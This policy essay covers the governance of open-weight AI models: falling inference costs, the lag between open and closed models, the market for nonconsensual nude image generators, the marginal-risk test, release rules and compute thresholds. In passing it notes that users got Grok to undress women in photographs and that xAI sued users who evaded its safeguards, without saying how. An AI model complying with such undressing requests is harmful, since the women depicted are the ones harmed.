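Theft and open release both let the recipient skip the cost of training. If a thief keeps the weights secret, only one more party has them, and that party still needs enough chips to run the model. But if the thief posts them online, the effect is the same as if the developer had released them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week later.

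### Thirteen times cheaper every year

Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate of how fast the price of a given AI capability falls (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The group looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates over three years. The price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

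At that rate, the price falls by a factor of 13 each year, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in about 2.7 years (13^2.7 is about 1,000).

The fall isn't steady, however. Roodman and Bye report that a newly reached level of performance gets cheaper at a rate of 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The rate makes a large difference to how long a capability stays expensive:

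| Yearly fall in price | Time to become 10 times cheaper | Time to become 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (just after a level is reached) | 6 months | 1.6 years, if the rate lasted |
| 13-fold (average) | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 18 months | 4.5 years |

Rates also vary by task, from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics in Epoch AI's data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a hazardous skill gets cheaper, so 13-fold is a rough guide.

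Some of the fall in prices may also be temporary. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying part of their customers' bills. If the subsidies ended, prices could fall more slowly or rise for a while, though anyone running a downloaded model would still pay only for the computing power.

The newest capabilities tend to be expensive. The FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks when they think for longer. Longer thinking costs more, so a user with a large budget can get results that others can only afford later. Rich governments and companies will therefore usually have a capability first, whether or not anyone restricts it.

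A capability can become cheap without becoming openly available. OpenAI made both of the models in the GPQA example, and it can monitor its customers and cut them off. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. That may be right about competition for ordinary customers, but someone planning a crime has a reason to choose an open-weight model, even if it is slower and costs more, because nobody is monitoring its use.

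### Running a model and training one

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is for running a model. The developer pays for training separately and upfront. Controls on chips and training work by keeping the number of developers small, which is possible only while training is expensive. Once someone publishes the weights, everyone else pays only to run the model.

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill costs $1 billion, and that this cost falls threefold a year. It would reach $1 million, which many more groups could afford, in a little over six years. The cost of running the model would fall a thousandfold in less than half that time. But if even one of the developers who can already afford the $1 billion publishes the model's weights, other groups won't have to wait for training to get cheaper.

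Spending at the frontier is rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money went on serving customers, but few organisations could afford even a tenth of the total. This fits Toner's point that the frontier is easy to watch while any fixed level of capability gets easier to reach.

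People without a data centre can try to train a model together by linking computers over the internet. The largest decentralised runs had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP by January 2026, about a thousandth of the computation behind xAI's Grok 4, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The biggest active network, Templar, reached about 9×10^17 operations per second, while a frontier data centre could theoretically reach 3×10^20. At those speeds, a training run of 6×10^26 FLOP would take the data centre about 23 days and Templar about 21 years. But the computation used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, so they may not stay this far behind.

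### How far open-weight models are behind

To measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models, researchers find the date when a closed model first matched its score. Using this method, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag on a popular index of overall ability. It had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about the same date, December 3. Dborin didn't trust the line, because he had repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed at just under five months the whole time. The closed models were still ahead on that date.

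Other estimates are similar. A Mozilla report put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The lag seems to be somewhat longer in hacking. Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI still gave that figure in late October.

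The measured gap between models depends heavily on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark is a product of its era. For example, a test that every recent model passes can't show any gap between them. They also say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The lag in months can therefore stay the same while open-weight models go from a curiosity to being useful, including to criminals.

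A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people's computers, but this delays widespread use only a little. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests.

All of these estimates probably understate how long defenders could have, because they count from when a company releases a model. The company may have had the model for months by then. It could lengthen the adaptation period by telling defenders what the model can do before releasing it. Delaying the release would also keep competitors from distilling the model.

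The estimates don't directly measure the effect of a restriction, since no worldwide ban on publishing weights exists, but they do suggest what some restrictions would achieve. If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind on December 3. If every open-weight model ahead of Amazon's Ergo, from any country, had been unavailable, the lag would have been 177 days. On that day's figures, an international agreement that removed those models would have added about three months to the lag. The lag might grow much longer if the agreement lasted, because open-weight models would stop improving while closed ones continued.

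### Faster progress since February 2026

The lag could soon change, because at least one leading company has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

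How this affects the lag depends on whether open-weight developers also speed up. If they are six months behind and continue at the old pace, they would reach OpenAI's February 2026 level in August 2026, so the lag wouldn't change at first. Over the following year, they would make as much progress as OpenAI made in less than two months after February 2026, so by August 2027 the lag would be about 16 months.

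If they sped up equally, the lag would stay at six months, but the loss would fall by 0.078 in that time instead of 0.011. Defenders would have to prepare for a much bigger change in the same time, and dangerous capabilities would reach the public sooner. Published research, distillation and staff who change jobs all make an equal speedup more likely.

OpenAI's acceleration may also be a one-off. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that two years of research then produced results all at once. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement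 artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

Even a reliable loss curve wouldn't show how many months open-weight developers lag in ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve in December, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. An open-weight developer could therefore catch up in ability while remaining well behind in loss.

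### Why mines and spyware were different

Landmines were cheap before anyone restricted them. The restrictions worked by cutting off the supply, so the low price didn't help buyers who couldn't find a seller. Cutting off supply wouldn't work for AI if even one capable developer published its model.

Phone exploits became more expensive, probably because phones became harder to hack. Spyware stops working when Apple or Google fixes the flaws it relies on, but a downloaded AI model keeps working whatever its developer does. Security updates can fix the software flaws the model finds, but they can't remove its knowledge of biology.

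### What stays scarce when answers are cheap

A model that does well on a benchmark may be much less useful in practice. *Notes*, METR's page of research updates, reports that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could not yet automate the organisation. When Epoch AI ran similar tests in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

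How much this protects people depends on how much an attacker loses by failing. A fraudster can send a thousand clumsy messages and profit if one works, but someone who ruins a laboratory procedure loses materials and perhaps weeks of work, and may not know what went wrong.

Trials with novices suggest that AI helps much more with answering questions about biology than with doing it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who used AI models to work on difficult biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

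*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to handling viruses, either with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

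This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, or about people who already have some training. A graduate student who is stuck on one step may gain more from good advice than a beginner who struggles with every step.

The price of the model hardly matters any more for a project of this kind. Having a model answer ten thousand GPQA-level questions cost about $3,000 in January 2025 and about $4 by mid-2026. A group with Aum Shinrikyo's budget could easily have paid either price. An AI model could have replaced some of the knowledge of Aum's chemists, but the cult would still have had to buy the precursors, build the plant and keep the police away.

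## What the standard implies for releasing model weights

Anyone can copy published model weights for free, and nobody can recall them. A government therefore can't cut off the supply by stopping the developer's next shipment, as it could with a landmine factory, which has to make every mine it sells. Sanctions might keep the developer from publishing its next model, but they wouldn't affect the copies people already have, and users can remove the safeguards built into those copies.

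Publishing a model's weights settles three of the five market indicators. The weights are free, any stranger can get a copy, and everyone with a copy can supply others. The other two are the skill required and the number of users, and the first largely determines the second. Running a model takes a suitable computer and some patience with technical problems, and most people would rather pay a small fee to someone who has both.

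### The businesses around a free model

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion is free to download, but many people do business around it. Some adapt the model, often through low-rank adaptation, which uses a handful of photographs to teach a general model to reproduce a particular person or style. Others run marketplaces for the adapted versions, build websites where the customer only has to upload a picture, or handle the payments. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable models since late 2022 that reproduce the likeness of real people.

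A government can regulate these businesses even when it can't control the weights. They need domain names, web hosting, advertising and a way to take money, and they get most of these from large companies with reputations to protect. These businesses also do most of the work of turning a free file into something an unskilled person can use, so the mass-market standard has to cover them as well as the developer.

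### Fake nude images

Such a market already exists for apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a real person, usually a woman or girl, into a realistic nude image. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, published in December 2025, reports that in 2023 general-purpose AI models made it possible to do this to anyone, using one photograph and no technical skill. That year girls in at least nine countries found out that male classmates had made such images of them.

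ISD found 181 websites offering the service in March 2026. Together they had about 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had nine million. These figures are modelled estimates, and the total counts a person once for each site they visit. Many visitors presumably never make an image. Some sites charge as little as $1 for a picture, and most give away a few to attract customers. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from Britain, only two checked that users were adults.

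Estimates of revenue from software that removes clothes from photographs vary widely because they cover different things. In July 2025 Indicator put the whole business at up to $36 million a year. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 102 listings in Apple's and Google's app stores for apps that could do this, and the apps had earned $117 million in total. That figure probably includes a lot of spending by people who wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swapping app. ISD's researchers found a website advertising that it has paid more than $2.6 million to people who bring in customers, at up to 40% of the revenue. If that is true, those customers alone spent at least $6.5 million.

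The market is more concentrated than it looks from the total of 181 websites. ISD examined 28 of them closely and found at least 12 groups of sites, each apparently run by a single operator. About three-quarters of the 181 used either Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages, though ISD doesn't suggest that either company knew what the sites were doing. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an earlier review of 85 sites by Lakatos, found that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

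Payment is harder to cut off. Some sites display familiar card logos but route the money through cryptocurrency firms. One site recruits "dealers" to take payments through their personal accounts and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Fake nudes are a mass-market product by every market indicator. A restriction could still reduce the number of people who make them, because a teenager who can't find a website for it may not bother to learn how to run a model at home. But it would do little about people who have already learned. Users of the forum 4chan share guides to making the images on their own computers with free software, which involves neither a payment company nor an app store.

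### Laws against the images and laws against the tools

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It does not restrict the tools used to make the images. Prosecutors have started to use it. CyberMaterial's *US France seize deepfake sites operators* reports that an Ohio man who had created more than 700 images pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, among other crimes.

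Britain has gone further. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it a crime to supply the tools for making these images.

Minnesota tried something similar with a law that took effect on August 1, 2026. It prohibited website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of intimate body parts that the original photograph didn't show. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated free speech, and on October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Some people who dislike Musk took his side, and Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment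 Lawsuit* (2026) calls the law very badly drafted.

A European Union ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 forbids marketing or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

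The meaning of "adequate" is unclear for an open-weight model whose safeguards a user can remove. Under guidelines on the EU's earlier AI bans, companies must not release a system "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose, even a general-purpose one (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025)). If regulators read the new ban the same way, it could limit the publication of image models in Europe. If they apply it only to finished apps, the weights will stay available and the ban will affect only the businesses that offer apps built on them.

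### What the restrictions have achieved so far

The most careful measurement is of image sharing. On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the most notorious sites for sharing fake pornography, shut down because a service provider had dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three other forums through September. For each forum, they combined the activity in its other pornography sections to estimate how many fake images people would have posted if neither event had happened.

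Posting went up. The section for fakes on one forum had about 737 more posts a week than the estimate, and a 4chan board where people mostly ask for fakes had about 3,300 more. The 4chan board averaged roughly 10,000 posts a week over the whole study. MrDeepfakes had hosted 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, so its former users probably can't account for the whole increase.

The evidence for the causal claim is weaker than the evidence for the totals. The increase on the first forum began in March, before the vote, and 4chan had been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote. A third forum had more posts labelled as AI-generated but no significant change in those labelled as fakes or celebrities. The study ended four months after the president signed the law, well before the prosecutions of 2026. It is good evidence that a new law and the loss of one big site didn't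 make people stop. It provides little evidence about restrictions on the tools, which neither event directly affected.

Restrictions on nudify tools have had mixed results. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 nudify sites, and 11 sites have shut down, "at least in California", as he said in Indicator's *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. But ten leading sites had 4% more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier. Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on ads for the apps. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 such ads for that year, and at least 4,431 that appeared after December 4.

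Apple and Google did better once they acted. In March 2026 ISD could still find the apps in both stores with obvious search terms, but by June the same searches returned nothing. Apps with more innocent descriptions may still have the same functions.

xAI's chatbot Grok is the best example of what a developer can do when it runs the model itself. Around New Year, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, often in a reply to the woman's own post. xAI limited image editing to paying customers on January 9, 2026, and added safeguards five days later. ISD counted more than 428,000 requests to change a woman's appearance between November and the end of March, most of them from late December to January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Some of the decline must be due to fading publicity,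 and xAI has since sued users who it alleges got around the safeguards. Even so, xAI changed what its tool would do for everyone within days. The developer of a published image model couldn't have done that at all.

The strictest laws are too recent to judge. ISD collected its traffic figures before Britain banned supplying the tools, and the EU ban is only days old.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with available tools. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, used this test in a 2024 report on open-weight models and recommended monitoring them instead of restricting them for now. The reasoning is sensible because, if a textbook already explains how to do something, withholding a model that repeats the textbook deprives people of the model without protecting anyone.

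The answer depends on what counts as "can already do". A useful test of marginal risk has to cover how much cheaper and easier the release makes the harm, as well as whether the harm was possible before. Someone on 4chan defended nudify apps to other users by comparing them to Photoshop, and a skilled person could indeed fake a nude photograph long before 2023. If only that possibility counted, an image model would add almost nothing. But few people had the skill or would spend an evening on it, and now anyone can do it for a dollar.

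Even a well-measured test has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose that a beginner has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous project with the internet alone, and that a regulator allows any model that adds no more than one percentage point to what is already possible. Ten developers then release one model each, in turn, and each model adds one point. All ten pass, and the beginner's chance is now 11%, even though the regulator would have rejected a single model that added ten points.

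Timing creates a similar problem. If five developers are about to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own release will make no difference, because the other four will publish theirs anyway.

A regulator could fix this by comparing every model with what people could do on a set date, such as the day the rule began. The tenth model would then fail the test. But if nine models almost as good are already public, blocking the tenth achieves very little, and its developer could fairly complain. A developer acting alone can't change what others have published, so it should ask what its own model adds to what is already public. A government's rule affects every developer, so the government should ask what all the releases together will add to what people could do on the set date.

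### Four possible release rules

**The most direct application of the mass-market standard is to withhold a model's weights only if releasing them would make a listed capability cheap and easy.** This resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal not to publish the weights of an expert-level AI virologist. Most models would be unaffected. The list should describe capabilities, not model size. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the 2024 report, points out that people make fake nudes and child abuse images with models well below the ten billion parameters at which its definition of a dual-use model began.

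The rule's effect depends on how evaluators test what is "easy". In the trials with novices described earlier, AI helped much more with biology problems at a computer than with laboratory work, so a model might be judged too dangerous to release on a written test but safe on a practical one. Evaluators would also have to test what a model can do after someone has adapted it. An image generator that refuses to draw nudes may need only a small add-on to produce them, and a strict regulator would then have to withhold nearly every good image generator from artists and designers. That seems a very large loss. Withholding an AI virologist would be a smaller one, because few people need it and a service could vet those who do.

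**Delaying release until defences exist** works best when someone can say what the defence is and when it will be ready. PHP's maintainers needed about ten weeks to write and coordinate their patches, and a developer could reasonably hold back a model for that long. Delay is much less suited to fake nudes, because no software update protects a photograph that is already online. The main defences are laws and the removal of images, and Britain didn't ban the tools until three years after schoolgirls began to be victims. A rule that requires waiting for defences without naming one could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for. A better rule would require the developer or the government to name the defence and set a date for reconsidering the delay.

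A developer can **release a model in stages through structured access**. It first offers the model to a few vetted users, then to paying customers, and publishes the weights only if nothing serious has gone wrong. Until then, it can still change its mind. Shevlane distinguishes between controls on use, such as vetting customers or blocking certain requests, and controls that stop people from modifying or copying the model. The first kind is of little value without the second. Google, for example, has offered face recognition that works only on a set list of celebrities, and only for approved customers. If Google published the software, a customer could probably extend the list to anyone.

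Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for staged release. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but people could find replacement code online. Shevlane argues that no amount of information lets someone do only good things with a model.

NTIA's main objection to withholding weights is that it makes models harder for outsiders to study, including for safety research. Structured access can partly address this by letting academics test a model without receiving a copy, though they would depend on the developer's permission. A harder problem is that the early stages of a release may not reveal much, because vetted hospitals and universities won't do what a criminal would. A year without incidents is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

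**Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data.** A model that was never trained on material about a dangerous technique may be unable to explain it, and this protection remains when the developer publishes the weights. An early undressing program, DeepNude, worked only on women's bodies because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. But users can train a model on what its developer left out. For images, that takes a handful of photographs. Virology would presumably take far more material and some expertise, so removing virology from the training data might stop a beginner even if it only slowed down a trained biologist. Removal also works poorly against hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing good software.

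No one rule suits every capability. Removing training data is most promising for biology, and a short delay before release is most promising for hacking. Neither would have done much about fake nudes.

American law may limit the government's power to impose any of these rules. Some commenters on NTIA's report argued that the Constitution protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts have held for source code, but others dispute this. Rules that developers adopt voluntarily don't raise this problem, and a law regulating payments to nudify sites raises less of it, if any.

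### What developers and governments did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models but don't publish the weights, so they practise structured access without its final stage. This lets them control each customer's access, but it hasn't limited hacking capabilities to vetted users. Calif broke into PHP using models that were available to any customer.

The American export controls of June, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, were a form of tiered access imposed by a government. Under the mass-market standard, nationality is a crude way to choose users. Such a rule excludes a French hospital that wants to check its software but not an American fraudster who can pay for access. The controls also applied to models that their developer could already monitor, and did nothing about weights that anyone can download.

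The leading Chinese open-weight developers, including the makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, publish their models' weights. Anyone who wants help with hacking without a company watching can therefore use a model only about half a year behind the best closed ones.

### If other countries publish anyway

NTIA warned in 2024 that American restrictions wouldn't remove the risks if other countries kept publishing capable models. This is a strong objection to acting alone, but its strength depends on who is ahead. If a rival at the same level publishes its weights, a developer that withholds its own gives up users and influence without keeping the capability off the market. A developer in the lead can delay the capability's spread for as long as its lead lasts, which for American companies is a few months. That is long enough to patch a program such as PHP, but far too short to replace the old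 servers in schools and hospitals or to develop new antiviral drugs.

A longer delay would require an agreement that included China. Such an agreement might be easier to get than a ban on building the models because, as Trager's argument suggests, a government could keep the capability for its own army and laboratories and give up only the right to release it to everyone. China also has a reason to agree, since it too would suffer from an engineered pandemic. But Chinese companies gain customers abroad by publishing model weights, and China's government may not want to give up the part of the market where it leads while it is behind in the most advanced AI. The agreement would also have to cover every other country with a capable developer.

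Without an agreement, a country can still regulate what its own companies build on foreign weights. Sellers can respond by spreading their business across jurisdictions. One of the busiest nudify sites, for example, has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. But it still relies on search engines, hosting companies and payment services, and the large companies that provide these mostly obey American, British and European law.

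Closing those routes would reduce the number of people who make fake nudes, because most of them want a ready-made website rather than having to set up a model themselves. It would do very little to stop someone who wants to engineer a virus, because that person can run a copy of the weights on a computer without going through an app store.

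## What the standard implies for compute thresholds

A government that wants to act before a developer publishes a model's weights can monitor the training, because a frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Several laws now use the amount of training compute to identify models that warrant attention, but none bans a model for exceeding the threshold.

### What the laws require at the end of 2026

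The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 key definitions* explains. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for weaknesses, secure it and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

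American laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 use the same figure, as does the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House.

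| Law or bill | Line | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Enforceable since August | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a report on each model; large developers also publish a safety plan |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours |
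| Illinois law | 10^26 | Mostly takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | In committee | Similar to Illinois's, with licensed evaluators for the largest developers |

The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois details come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

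In all three states, most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California doesn't set standards for their safety plans. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow its own plan, and up to $3 million for each later one.

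The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days, renewable, on a final one. It would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23. In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An older bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require the Department of Energy to test every model above 10^26 operations. Congress has not passed any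 of these proposals.

Under all the laws in force, a developer can exceed the compute threshold and still publish its model's weights. The RAISE Act requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, but they may still publish those weights. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment. A suspension order would come too late if the weights were already public.

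The state laws avoid one problem with marginal risk: each release raises the baseline for the next. California and New York exclude only information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. The FRONTIER Act repeats this exclusion, but it also defines weapons risk as help "that is not publicly available". A developer might argue that help from a published model is publicly available, which would bring the problem back.

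### How a capability slips under the line

A fixed compute threshold covers the first models to reach a capability but misses later models that reach it with less compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / g^t FLOP after t years.

An older estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2024, put g at about three. The experiments by Patel and Han described earlier found a 44-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year, though they used very small models. The last row below is a guess at what might happen if AI took over much of the research.

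| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after 2 years | FLOP needed after 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will need well under the American threshold after two years, but still just over the European one. After three years it will need less than both. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the same capability would then cost $3.7 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

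This has arguably happened already. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests when it came out in January 2025, and anyone could download it. Judging from the model size and training data DeepSeek disclosed, training R1's base model took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

By the mass-market standard, these laws work backwards. They apply while a few rich companies have the capability, and stop applying as more suppliers acquire it and some give it away.

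Distillation brings a capability below the compute threshold even faster. To address this, an early version of the New York State Senate's bill also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, regardless of how much compute it took. The final law omits this clause. The clause would have been hard to enforce against a foreign company that had collected a frontier model's answers through fraudulent accounts, but it would have covered an American company that published a distilled copy of its own best model.

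### Computation after training

Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because reasoning models gain so much from longer thinking. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that o1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

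Adding the computation a model uses for thinking to the total wouldn't help much. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (word fragment), and running the model takes two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A user who had it think for a billion tokens, far more than most problems need, would add 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 30,000, and the model would stay below both thresholds. A regulator could instead count all users' computation together, but then a popular homework helper would cross a threshold while a dangerous model with a few users would not.

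Even the total computation used in training is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. They also ask what happens when a model keeps learning after its release. The states have settled only part of this, by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable answers, and regulators would have to audit its training records to find out whether it had.

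### What a threshold can still do

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as a first filter. A regulator can't examine every model, but a developer can estimate the computation a model will need before training starts, and an outsider can check it. They think a threshold should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, but shouldn't be the only basis for deciding what a developer must do about them. This argument is only slightly weakened if a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because a new and dangerous capability will usually appear first in one of the largest models.

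Laws that set compute thresholds also include ways to correct them. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. One criterion is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, which is similar to one of the market indicators. California's technology department must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

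But most of the pressure is to raise the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review its thresholds at least every two years and take account of better algorithms, but would only allow increases.

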